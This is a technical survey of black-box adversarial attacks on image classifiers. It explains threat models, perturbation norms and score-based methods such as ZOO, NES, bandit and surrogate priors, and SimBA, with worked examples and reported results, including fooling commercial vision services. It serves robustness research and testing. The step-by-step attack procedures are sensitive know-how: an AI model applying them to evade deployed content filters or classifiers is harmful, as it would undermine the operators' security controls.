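# Black-box adversarial attacks that use only model outputs, and the Wasserstein threat model

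## What an attacker can see, change and spend

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. People usually cannot tell the changed image from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and produced one from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. These attacks matter for security because someone may want to get a forbidden picture past a content filter. They also matter for testing because a deliberate search may find a rare failure that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

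The first attacks on deep networks needed the network's internal weights. A customer of a commercial image-recognition service cannot see the weights but can send in images and read the replies, and the provider may charge for each image. Attacks that work under these conditions are called black-box attacks. A query is one input sent to the model together with the output it returns, and much of the research on black-box attacks aims to reduce the number of queries needed.

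### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image x as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 of them. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another collection, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes classification in two steps. A function F turns the d values into one score per class, and the scores add up to 1. The label C(x) is the class with the highest score.

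*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture of a bagel that one neural network classifies as a piano after a small perturbation. Suppose the classifier has only three classes. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Bagel | Pretzel | Piano | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | bagel |
| Changed image A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | bagel |
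| Changed image B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | pretzel |
| Changed image C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | piano |

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so B and C both count as successes. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, so if that label is "piano", only C counts. Targeted attacks are harder, but on some data they are more informative. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has many closely related classes, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses targeted attacks on ImageNet for this reason.

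For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues measure progress by the best wrong score minus the score of the original label:

S(x′) = max F_c(x′) over all wrong classes c, minus F_bagel(x′)

This margin is −0.50 for the original, −0.25 for A and +0.05 for B. The attack succeeds when S is positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where S is zero, so "bagel" ties with the highest-scoring other label and a tiny change to the input can change the prediction.

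*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how a tiny change can move an image across the boundary. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ρ, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the contributions change the sum in the same direction, and it shifts by ρ × d × the average size of a weight. With ρ = 0.01 and an average weight size of 0.1, the shift is 0.78 for an MNIST digit and about 150 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Under random changes, most of the contributions cancel. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none. The attacker's difficulty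 is therefore to find the right direction among d dimensions.

### Levels of access

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The gradient is a list of d numbers, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. One calculation therefore gives the attacker a direction in which to change the whole image.

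In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's scores, which are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for the original bagel and (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) for image A. The bagel score fell, so the change was in a useful direction, but the attacker had to use a query to learn this. In a decision-based attack, the model returns "bagel" for both images, so the attacker can't tell that A has halved the margin. A small change alters the label only at the decision boundary, so label-only methods such as the Boundary Attack search there.

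Many papers call the score-based setting "soft-label" and the decision-based setting "hard-label". Some real services fit neither setting exactly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) adds a partial-information setting, in which the service reveals only some of the scores. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "gray-box" for cases between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

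Researchers have disagreed somewhat about which setting is realistic. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that deployed systems rarely expose scores. Yet Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used scores from Google Cloud Vision, a public service. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that some commercial interfaces now withhold scores on purpose. Both settings exist, and a provider can switch a system between them by changing what it returns.

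### Borrowing gradients from another model

An attacker can use gradients without seeing the target's weights by building a surrogate model, running a white-box attack on it, and submitting the resulting images to the target. These transfer attacks rest on an observation by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. In their tests on MNIST networks, between 2% and 87% of the examples fooled the second network, depending on the pair.

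Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack on remote services. They started with a small set of images, 100 digits in one experiment, and queried the target for labels. They trained a surrogate on those labels, then used its gradients to generate new images in directions where its output was changing fast. They labelled the new images with the target too and trained the surrogate again. After 800 queries, a simple surrogate yielded adversarial examples that fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. All of these queries went into training the surrogate, so an attacker who has trained one can craft examples for thousands of images without querying the target again.

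The conditions favoured the attack, though, because the targets were digit classifiers and it could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brendel and colleagues noted that nobody had shown that the same method works on more varied photographs. Li and colleagues add that it does poorly at targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues report that surrogate-assisted methods become much less effective when the surrogate and the target have different architectures. These weaknesses are a major reason to use attacks that query the target directly.

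### Measuring the change

Without some limit on the change, an attacker could replace the bagel with a photograph of a piano. Most work sets the limit with an L-p norm, which measures the size of a change from the per-pixel differences. Take a grey image of four pixels:

original: (0.20, 0.60, 0.40, 0.80)
changed: (0.25, 0.55, 0.75, 0.45)
difference: (+0.05, −0.05, +0.35, −0.35)

- L0 counts the changed pixels: 4.
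- L2 is the root of the summed squares: √(0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.1225 + 0.1225) = √0.25 = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.35.

The perturbation budget ρ is the largest distance allowed between the original and the changed input. With ρ = 0.4, the change above is within budget under L-infinity but over budget under L2. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret a budget, and conventions differ even for the same norm. Brendel and colleagues square the L2 distance and divide by the number of input values, so the L2 distance of 0.5 above would become 0.0625. A common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

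None of the three norms depends on where the pixels are. Rearranging the four differences among the positions leaves all three unchanged, so they are the same whether brightness has moved to a neighbouring pixel or to the far corner. The Wasserstein distance is larger for the far corner because it takes into account how far the brightness moves.

Carlini and colleagues concede that L-p limits are a poor match for real threats, where an attacker need not keep per-pixel differences small. They defend the limits as a minimum test because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though a model that passes may still be vulnerable to those attacks.

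### Two ways to state the attack

With a distance D chosen, researchers pose the attacker's problem in two forms. One asks for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimise D(x′, x) subject to C(x′) ≠ C(x)

The other fixes the limits in advance:

find x′ such that C(x′) ≠ C(x), D(x′, x) ≤ ρ, using at most B queries

For a targeted attack, "C(x′) = target" replaces the inequality between labels. B is the query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks (2020)* sets out the usual rule that an attack fails on an image if it has not succeeded after B queries. The first form suits the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image with a wrong label and moves it towards the original. SimBA, the method of Guo and colleagues, fits the second form because it starts from the original and lowers the score of the correct label.

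If attacks were perfect and queries unlimited, the two forms would give the same information, because an attack could succeed within ρ exactly when the smallest successful change was no larger than ρ. Real attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. Finding one at distance 0.8 proves that the smallest successful change is at most 0.8, but a failed search doesn't rule out that a better search would succeed. Adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a given attack and budget, is therefore only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against every possible attack within that budget.

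Guo and colleagues judge attacks on success rate, number of queries and size of the change. A comparison needs all three, because an attack can improve on one by doing worse on another. Queries also cost money. Google charged $1.50 per thousand images at the time of their work, so an attack that needed 100,000 queries would have cost $150 for one picture.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

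Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack, and several black-box methods imitate it with estimated gradients. In the L-infinity version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each round computes

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + s · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, s is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest allowed input. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is ρ = 0.03, the step is s = 0.02, and the gradient stays positive. The first step takes the pixel to 0.52. The second would take it to 0.54, so the projection sets it to 0.53, the highest value allowed. Under L-infinity, the projection clips each pixel separately. A single step of size ρ is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

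Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a two-level problem. PGD approximates the worst allowed version of each training image, and the model's weights are chosen to minimise the loss on those versions. Their CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attacks and 64% accurate against weaker black-box and transfer attacks. The model was the same in both cases, so the 18-point gap came only from the attacker's position. Protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues found this defence sound, but noted that training on L-infinity examples gives only limited robustness under other distance measures.

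### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues named this gradient masking. For instance, a model's scores may be nearly constant in a small neighbourhood of each image and change abruptly just outside it. PGD then has no useful gradient to follow, even though the model misclassifies a nearby image.

In their own experiments, they trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples of size 0.15 and attacked it with changes of size 0.3. Examples computed directly on the defended model fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those computed on a surrogate, by an attacker with less information, fooled it 38.54% of the time. Since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, Athalye and colleagues list this reversal among the warning signs of masked gradients. They examined nine defences from a leading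 2018 conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one in part. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports the same problem in a later defence, whose loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples. It concludes that two existing tests would have exposed the masking.

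Black-box attacks are thus both a threat and a way to check white-box results. Brendel and colleagues point out that flat regions and added randomness also spoil the gradients that an attacker estimates from scores, but have less effect on attacks that use only the label.

### Access and allowed changes are separate choices

A threat model states what the attacker sees, what changes are allowed, and what counts as success. Some papers, including one by Chen and colleagues, use the term only for what the attacker sees, which makes it easy to confuse that with the allowed changes. The two vary independently. An attacker may face an L2, L-infinity or Wasserstein limit whether they see only labels or have the model's weights.

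Levels of access are ordered, because anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can read off the label. A model that is robust to every white-box attack is therefore also robust to every black-box attack under the same limits. Sets of allowed changes often have no such order. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence designed for L2 changes of up to 1.5, which an attacker defeats with L-infinity changes below 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.1 to all 3,072 values has an L2 size of about 5.5, well over the L2 limit of 1.5. A change of 0.5 to a single value is within the L2 limit but five times the L-infinity limit. Neither set contains the other, so Carlini and colleagues count the L-infinity result as useful information about the model, but not as a break of the defence.

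## Estimating gradients from confidence scores

An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute directly. The attacker chooses a quantity f(x) to increase, computed only from the scores, such as the margin S from the previous section or the logarithm of the target class's score. Querying a slightly changed image shows how much f changes. Enough of these measurements give an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker can use in projected gradient descent. This can take many queries because an image has many input values and the attacker needs a new estimate after every step.

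### Finite differences

The slope of f for input value number i is approximately

g_i ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

Here h is a small number, and e_i is an image that is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Suppose f is the piano score and h is 0.001. If raising the red value of one pixel by h gives a score of 0.1002 and lowering it by h gives 0.0998, the estimated slope is 0.0004 / 0.002 = 0.2.

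A one-sided difference, (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h, needs only one new query per input value, because every slope estimate reuses the query at x, but it is less accurate than a two-sided difference. In a two-sided difference, the curvature of f shifts both readings by the same amount and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves an error roughly proportional to h², compared with h for the one-sided difference. Making h tiny doesn't solve the problem, because the difference between the readings then becomes too small to distinguish from rounding error and noise.

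A full two-sided gradient estimate takes 2d queries, where d is the number of input values. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so one gradient requires 301,056 queries. At the $1.50 per thousand images that Google once charged, a single step of the attack would cost about $450.

### ZOO works coordinate by coordinate

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, avoided the full gradient by updating a few input values at a time. Their attack picks a value at random, measures its slope with two queries, changes it, and moves on. In practice it handles 128 values per round, or 256 queries. It seeks the smallest change that succeeds, by minimising

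‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( 0, max log F_i(x′) − log F_t(x′) )

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the L2 distance, t is the target class, the inner maximum runs over all other classes, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score.

The logarithms matter because a well-trained network often gives nearly all of its score to one class. In one test, a network gave "bagel" 97.0% and "grand piano" 0.0006%. Doubling the piano score adds only 0.000006 to it, but adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm.

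For large images, Chen and colleagues also cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072 by optimising a perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarging it to the network's input size of 299 × 299 pixels. If the loss stopped falling, they moved to a finer grid and sampled most often in the regions where the perturbation was already large.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, with L2 changes close to those of a strong white-box attack. Its untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs, but with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's. Each ImageNet attack could run for up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries. That is fewer than the 536,406 queries needed to estimate one full gradient on this network, but still far too many for most real services. The team chose the bagel as a harder case because the untargeted attack had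 failed on it. Getting the network to classify it as a grand piano took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

An attacker can also change all the input values at once, along a random direction. Ilyas and colleagues took this approach from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimising functions without gradients. NES replaces f(x) by its average over noisy copies of the image:

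J(x) = E[ f(z) ], with z = x + h·u

Each of the d entries of u is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Moving x changes how likely each copy z is, but not the value of f at z. The gradient of J therefore needs only the gradient of the Gaussian density, whose logarithm has gradient (z − x)/h² = u/h with respect to x. This gives

∇J(x) = (1/h) · E[ f(x + h·u) · u ]

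The right-hand side contains only values of f, which the attacker can get by querying. The directions u and −u are equally likely, so the attacker can query both and average over q such pairs:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [ ( f(x + h·u_i) − f(x − h·u_i) ) / 2h ] · u_i

The fraction is a two-sided finite difference along u_i. When h is small, it approximately equals the inner product u_i · g, where g is the true gradient. Each pair of queries adds the direction u_i to the estimate, weighted by how fast f rises along u_i. The sum is correct on average because the entries of u are independent and the contributions from wrong directions cancel. The estimate takes 2q queries, whatever the size of the image.

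Ilyas and colleagues used the sign of this estimate in projected gradient descent, with 50 noisy copies per estimate, to run targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. That is about 2% of the queries needed for one full finite-difference gradient. They estimated that their attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO, but didn't compare the two directly because ZOO minimises an L2 distance.

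The estimate also works when a service reveals only its top scores. The service usually doesn't return the target class for the original image, so the attacker has no target score to measure. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the target class and alternated between pulling it towards the original and raising the target's score. With only the top class and its score visible, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. They also used the method to make Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers "dog", with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

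### How much of the gradient the attacker sees

A single random direction is almost useless because it is usually nearly at right angles to the gradient. The cosine between a random direction u of length 1 and the gradient is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squares of u's d components add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The same is true of u's component along the gradient, which equals the cosine, so the cosine's typical size is 1/√d, or 1/388 for the 224 × 224 photograph.

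If the attacker measures slopes along q orthonormal directions (each of length 1, all at right angles to one another), the squared slopes add up to q/d of the gradient's squared length on average. The best estimate built from them has a cosine of about √(q/d) with the true gradient. Random directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles, so the NES estimate does almost as well. With 50 directions, the cosine is 0.018. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 37,600 directions, or 75,000 queries.

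Single pixel values are also orthonormal directions, so measuring 50 of them captures 50/d on average too. But random directions have a large advantage under an L-infinity budget. Measuring 50 pixel values reveals which way to move only those 50. The NES estimate gives a weak hint about every value, and every value can change by the full ρ. If the gradient is spread fairly evenly over the image, following these hints raises f roughly fifty times as much as moving the 50 measured values.

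### Why a poor estimate is enough

The linear model in the previous section shows why an inaccurate estimate of the gradient is enough. Perfect knowledge of the gradient shifted the model's output by about 150 for a 224 × 224 photograph. An estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.018 to the true gradient gets only about 51% of the signs right, so most of the gains and losses cancel. The output still shifts by 2 to 3, which is more than the 0.78 that perfect knowledge gave on an MNIST digit. Having more input values makes the gradient harder to estimate, but it also increases the shift that an inaccurate estimate can produce.

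Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested this on a real network. When they kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and set the others at random, a single gradient-sign step of size 0.05 still fooled the network on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct, well above the 51% of a typical NES estimate. An attack compensates for less accurate estimates by taking many steps. The gradient changes slowly, so its contribution builds up from step to step, while the errors are independent and partly cancel. If the gradient didn't change at all, 230 steps with 25 pairs each would amount to 5,750 directions and a cosine of about 0.15 on a 299 × 299 image.

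### The limit without prior knowledge

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues then asked whether a better formula could estimate the gradient more accurately from the same queries. Each measured slope gives one linear equation about the gradient. When the number of equations k is far below the number of unknowns d, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. The least-squares method picks the shortest one. Ilyas and colleagues proved that this estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator if the measurement errors are Gaussian and equally large in all directions, and cited a similar result for the case where k is much smaller than d. They also proved that the NES estimate is close to the least-squares estimate when k/d is small.

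Their explicit bound on the gap between the NES and least-squares estimates is loose. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized input, it allows the estimates' inner products with the gradient to differ by 1.25 times the gradient's squared length, which is more than they can ever differ. A more convincing reason to expect similar estimates is that random directions are nearly orthogonal. If g is the gradient and the rows of A are the directions, NES computes AᵀAg and least squares computes Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Ag. These are close when AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix, as it is for suitably scaled random directions.

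The optimality also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Ilyas and colleagues found two useful kinds of prior knowledge:

- **Time.** Successive gradients along an NES attack have a cosine of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good guess at the next gradient.
- **Tiles.** Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Averaging the gradient over square tiles keeps much of its direction and divides the number of unknowns by the number of pixels in a tile.

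Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduce the number of unknowns in a 299 × 299 colour image from 268,203 to about 7,500. With the same number of queries, the estimate's cosine similarity to the part of the gradient that tiles can represent is about six times as high. The team also checked whether most of the gradient is in a few components, which would allow other shortcuts, and found that it isn't.

### The bandit algorithm

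NES discards its estimate after every step. *Prior Convictions* instead keeps a running guess v at the gradient and corrects it a little at a time. The method comes from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the option chosen. For an L2 budget, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two variants of the guess, v + a·u and v − a·u, where a is a small number.
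2. Move the image slightly along each variant and query the model on both results.
3. Shift v towards the variant that gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.
4. Take a step on the image along v, and start the next round from the updated v.

Each round uses two queries. The algorithm applies the time prior by carrying v over from one step to the next. For the tile prior, v has one entry per tile and colour, and the algorithm enlarges it to full size before each query. An L-infinity version uses a different update rule that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1.

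Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 ImageNet images, with untargeted attacks on the Inception-v3 network and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Method | Failures, L-infinity | Average queries, L-infinity | Failures, L2 | Average queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandit, time and tile priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

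These averages cover only successful attacks, which hides part of the gain. Under L-infinity, the time prior seems to need slightly more queries than NES because it also succeeds on difficult images where NES fails. On the images where NES succeeded, the time prior needed 1,214 queries on average. With both priors, the attack needed 703 queries on these images under L-infinity and 999 under L2, which is 2.5 to 3 times fewer than NES.

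On VGG16, however, the bandit attack failed more often than NES under L2 (17.2% against 11.6%). The settings had been tuned on Inception-v3 and were reused unchanged.

### Mixing in a surrogate's gradient

A surrogate model offers a different kind of prior. Its gradient costs no queries, and it may point roughly the same way as the target's. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, used it to tilt the random directions. If v is now the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, each query direction is

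u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r_i

where r_i is a random direction at right angles to v. The weight λ sets how far the attacker trusts the surrogate. At λ = 1 every direction is v, and at λ = 0 the attack ignores it.

Cheng and colleagues derived the best weight from α, the cosine between v and the true gradient. It is 0 if α² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2), it is 1 if α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), and in between it is

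λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1)

For a 224 × 224 photograph and q = 50, the weight stays small over most of the range and then climbs steeply. It is 0.011 at α = 0.01, 0.025 at α = 0.02 and 0.17 at α = 0.025, and it reaches 1 just below α = 0.026. Above that, the attack uses the surrogate's gradient directly and doesn't need the 50 queries. A surrogate that looks very poor by ordinary standards can be good enough, because 50 random directions reach only 0.018 on the same scale.

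The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it from the gradient's length and its inner product with v. A finite difference along v gives the inner product. Finite differences along ten random directions give a rough estimate of the length, which the attack updates only every ten steps. If α is negative, the attacker reverses v, so a surrogate gradient that points the wrong way is just as useful.

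The team attacked three networks with 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-152, a large network, as the surrogate. The table gives the average number of queries per successful untargeted attack under L2, with success rates in brackets.

| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,718 (95.5%) | 1,081 (98.7%) | 969 (98.4%) |
| Bandit, time and tile priors | 874 (97.2%) | 278 (94.9%) | 512 (96.8%) |
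| Random directions | 1,309 (97.7%) | 749 (99.8%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| With surrogate | 745 (98.1%) | 331 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| With surrogate and tiles | 649 (99.1%) | 250 (99.8%) | 232 (99.6%) |

The surrogate cut the average by 43% on Inception-v3 and by 61% on ResNet-50, which is in the same family as the surrogate. The L2 budget was about 16 for an Inception-v3 image, while *Prior Convictions* describes 4 as typical, so the success rates in the two tables are hard to compare.

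### When the surrogate is a poor match

With a fixed weight, the attack can perform worse than it does without a surrogate. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.05, plain random directions fooled Inception-v3 94.4% of the time with an average of 1,565 queries. With λ fixed at 0.5, success fell to 85.4% and the average rose slightly, to 1,578. At that weight, all query directions have a common component that makes up half of their squared length, so the attacker keeps measuring the slope along that component and learns little about the rest of the gradient. The adaptive weight raised success to 93.8% and cut the average to 979 queries.

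Even a good surrogate becomes less useful as the attack goes on. Cheng and colleagues found that the cosine between the two models' gradients fell over successive steps, and the best weight fell with it. This is a weakness of pure transfer attacks, which have no way to detect when the surrogate's gradients become misleading.

Another remedy is to improve the surrogate during the attack. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, did this with the results of queries the attacker had already made. Each query shows how much a known change to the image moved the target's log-score. They trained the surrogate so that its gradient predicted the same movement and its scores matched the target's. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes another option, an ensemble of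 surrogates, which helps the adversarial examples generalise.

All of this assumes that the attacker already has a suitable model. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many attacks with priors depend on transfer from a surrogate or on extra training. The tile and time priors don't need a surrogate or extra training.

### Score-based estimators since 2019

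*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) lists seven new score-based attacks from June 2019 to May 2020. Most of the work in this period aimed to use fewer queries or make smaller changes to the input. One of the seven, ZO-NGD, uses the same query results to estimate both the gradient and how sensitive the model's output is in different directions, then rescales its steps based on that sensitivity.

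Recent papers have mostly kept the random-direction estimate and applied it to new problems. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) uses the NES formula to test how robust the efficiency of models that process both images and text is when the attacker cannot compute gradients. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses random directions against text-recognition software, because a page scanned at full resolution has too many pixels to measure one by one. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six existing score-based attacks, including NES, the bandit attack and SimBA, to steer an image generator towards adversarial images. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends the surrogate prior to attacks that see only labels.

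*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) does change the optimiser itself. It introduces GS-PowerHP, which, like NES, works on a noise-averaged version of the objective. On 100 ImageNet images, GS-PowerHP had a success rate of 78%, compared with 47% for an earlier method of the same type that made changes of similar size. The comparison covers only general-purpose optimisers, so it doesn't establish an advantage over attacks that use tiles or a surrogate. In October 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still called gradient estimation the most prominent approach to black-box attacks and named random search as the main alternative.

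## Random search with confidence scores: SimBA and the Square Attack

Random search does not estimate the gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the model on the changed image, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. Every query therefore tests a change that the attacker can keep, whereas a gradient-estimation attack uses a batch of queries to estimate the gradient before each update to the image.

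SimBA and the Square Attack have become standard methods of this kind. SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, adds small changes along one direction at a time, which keeps their total L2 size low. The Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the whole perturbation budget from the start and rearranges it in square patches. In 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* still gives these two as its examples of random search.

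### SimBA step by step

SimBA needs a step size s and a list of orthonormal directions. The simplest list is the pixel basis, in which each direction is a single input value. An untargeted attack then runs as follows:

1. Query the original image and note the score of the correct class.
2. Draw a direction q at random from those not yet used.
3. Add s·q to the current image and query the result. If the correct class's score has fallen, keep the change and go to step 5.
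4. Otherwise subtract s·q from the current image and query again. If the score has fallen, keep this change. If not, leave the image as it was.
5. Stop if another class now has the highest score. Otherwise go back to step 2.

A targeted attack keeps the changes that raise the target class's score. Guo and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, and their code is under 20 lines long.

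For example, take the four-pixel grey image from the first section, (0.20, 0.60, 0.40, 0.80), with s = 0.2. Suppose the classifier gives it a bagel score of 0.70. The scores in this example are invented.

| Draw | Change tried | Resulting image | Bagel score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pixel 3, +0.2 | (0.20, 0.60, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.58 | keep |
| 2 | pixel 1, +0.2 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.61 | reject |
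| 2 | pixel 1, −0.2 | (0.00, 0.60, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.59 | reject |
| 3 | pixel 4, +0.2 | (0.20, 0.60, 0.60, 1.00) | 0.66 | reject |
| 3 | pixel 4, −0.2 | (0.20, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60) | 0.41 | keep |

If the pretzel score for the last image is 0.47, the label is now "pretzel" and the attack stops. It has used six queries, including the one on the original. The total change is (0, 0, +0.2, −0.2), with an L2 size of 0.28.

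SimBA never draws the same direction twice. A second step along the same direction could undo the first, which would waste queries. It could also add to the first, giving two steps of size s a combined L2 size of 2s, compared with 1.41s for two steps at right angles.

### A limit on the size of the change

After T draws, the total change is

δ = b_1·q_1 + b_2·q_2 + … + b_T·q_T

where each b_t is +s, −s or, if the attack rejected both signs, 0. Multiplying out the squared length of δ gives one term b_t·b_u·(q_t · q_u) for every pair of draws. The inner product q_t · q_u is 0 for two different directions and 1 for a direction with itself, so only T terms remain:

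‖δ‖² = b_1² + b_2² + … + b_T² ≤ T·s²

The L2 size is therefore at most s√T, and it reaches this limit if the attack keeps a change at every draw. In the example, the limit is 0.2 × √3 = 0.35, and the actual size is smaller because the second draw produced no change. Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't push the size past the limit, since it can only bring a value closer to the original.

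With s = 0.2 and T = 400, the limit is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The attacker knows before starting that 400 draws will use at most 801 queries and change the image by at most 4.

The step size sets the trade between queries and perturbation size. Halving s to 0.1 allows 1,600 draws within the same limit of 4, but each step also lowers the score by less. Guo and colleagues found that the average drop is almost proportional to s. If each kept step lowers the score by m·s, a total drop of R takes T = R/(m·s) kept steps, and the final size is

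s√T = √(s·R/m)

Halving s therefore doubles the number of steps needed for the same drop in the score, and makes the final change about 29% smaller.

The total change is only weakly aligned with the gradient, like a gradient estimate from a few random directions. Guo and colleagues argue that weak alignment is enough when the decision boundary is close, because many directions then lead across it.

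### Low-frequency directions

A step in the pixel basis changes one value by 0.2, or 51 of the 256 brightness levels. The bound holds for any orthonormal directions, so the attacker can also use waves that spread a small change over the whole image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, writes an image as a sum of such waves. In a row of n pixels, numbered from i = 0, the wave with frequency j is proportional to

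cos( (π/n) · (i + ½) · j )

For a row of four pixels, scaled to length 1, some of these waves are:

- j = 0: (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50), the same everywhere.
- j = 1: (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), a smooth slope.
- j = 3: (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), which changes sign at every pixel.

In a photograph, each direction is a horizontal wave multiplied by a vertical one, in a single colour. At 224 × 224 pixels, a step of 0.2 along such a direction changes no value by more than 0.0018, less than half a brightness level, but it has the same L2 size as changing one pixel value by 0.2.

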